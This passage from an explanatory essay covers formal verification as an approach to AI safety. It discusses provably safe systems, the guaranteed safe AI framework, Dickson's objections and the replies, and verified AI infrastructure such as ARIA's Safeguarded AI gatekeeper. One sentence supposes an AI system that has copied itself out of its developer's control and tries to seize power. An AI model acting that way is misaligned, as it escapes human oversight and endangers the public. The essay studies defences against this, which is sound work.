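Some researchers want to base AI safety in general on proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that even an AI system much more intelligent than people cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They proposed that powerful software and hardware should operate only with a proof that they meet their safety requirements. They also hoped that AI could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

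In one example, Tegmark and Omohundro described a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, spreads it with drones and publicises the attack through social media. They argued that provably safe infrastructure could stop the plot at every stage. For instance, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety.

The following year David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a framework that they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts, and the dosing controller offers a small example of each:

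- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. For the dosing controller, this is the equation for the concentration of the drug.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Here, the concentration must never exceed L.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. Marabou and Rocq do this together, except that Marabou's part comes without a checkable proof.

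If the world model includes probabilities, the proof may give an upper limit on the chance of harm instead of ruling out harm.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. He thought guarantees could at best cover rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods. He compared the approach to the models that structural engineers use for bridges, which are useful but don't prove that a bridge will stand.

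Dickson also argued that the most serious threats are too complex to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting what it does in a human body.

A commenter called the DNA example a straw man, and the example does overlook simpler specifications. For instance, a synthesiser could make a sequence only if an approved laboratory has signed it. This rule involves no biology, and we can prove that the machine's software obeys it. But the proof covers only the signature check, so people still have to judge whether the sequence is dangerous, and they can be wrong.

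Omohundro replied in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that AI theorem provers were improving rapidly. He cited experts who expected them to reach the level of a human PhD by 2026, which he thought would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. He also stressed that people can design systems to be verifiable.

The forecast about theorem provers came true, as the proofs of libsignal and xv6 show. But better provers don't resolve Dickson's main objection, which concerns the world model. A prover can derive everything that follows from the equation for vancomycin without revealing that the gut hardly absorbs the drug. AI may also help people build better models, but they have to test those models with experiments, and experiments on human bodies or whole societies are slow or unacceptable. Dickson's objection is weakest for computers themselves because,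 as Barwise noted, people can model them better than most things.

Supporters of proof also argue that as AI systems become better at finding vulnerabilities, they are likely to find and exploit every one in a complex system, so a system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. This is a persuasive argument that software needs proofs, but it doesn't show that proofs are possible for every kind of harm.

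### Verifying the infrastructure around AI

Much recent work has the more modest aim of verifying the ordinary software on which AI systems run. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It acknowledges that proofs cannot remove every risk, but predicts that they will eliminate whole classes of vulnerabilities and that AI coding agents will make such proofs affordable.

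*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* gives a further reason: a well-protected electricity grid might make it harder for an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control to seize power. Such protection may not be worth its cost against human attackers, but it could be against a much more capable AI system. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of formal-methods experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving asked whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs.

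The British research agency ARIA has moved in this direction too. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led, set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the programme now has two technical areas. One funds long-term, speculative work on the theory and tools for AI-enabled formal methods, and the other pays teams to apply existing methods to important real problems. The programme still has the ambitious long-term aim of developing AI that people can trust with work that now needs human oversight at every step.

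In 2026 ARIA invited proposals for using AI-enabled formal methods in cybersecurity. The teams it funds must build production-quality critical software, with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of these projects, Keystone, which involves Imperial College London and EPFL. Keystone aims to produce verified software for running language models on servers.

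Such a server often handles requests from many customers on the same graphics processor. If it fails to keep the requests apart, one customer's data could leak to another. An attacker who found a way to crash the server could cut off every customer. Isolation and freedom from crashes are properties of ordinary software, and a specification can state them without defining harmlessness. A proof of isolation could treat the model's weights as arbitrary numbers, so it would not need repeating for each new model of the same design.
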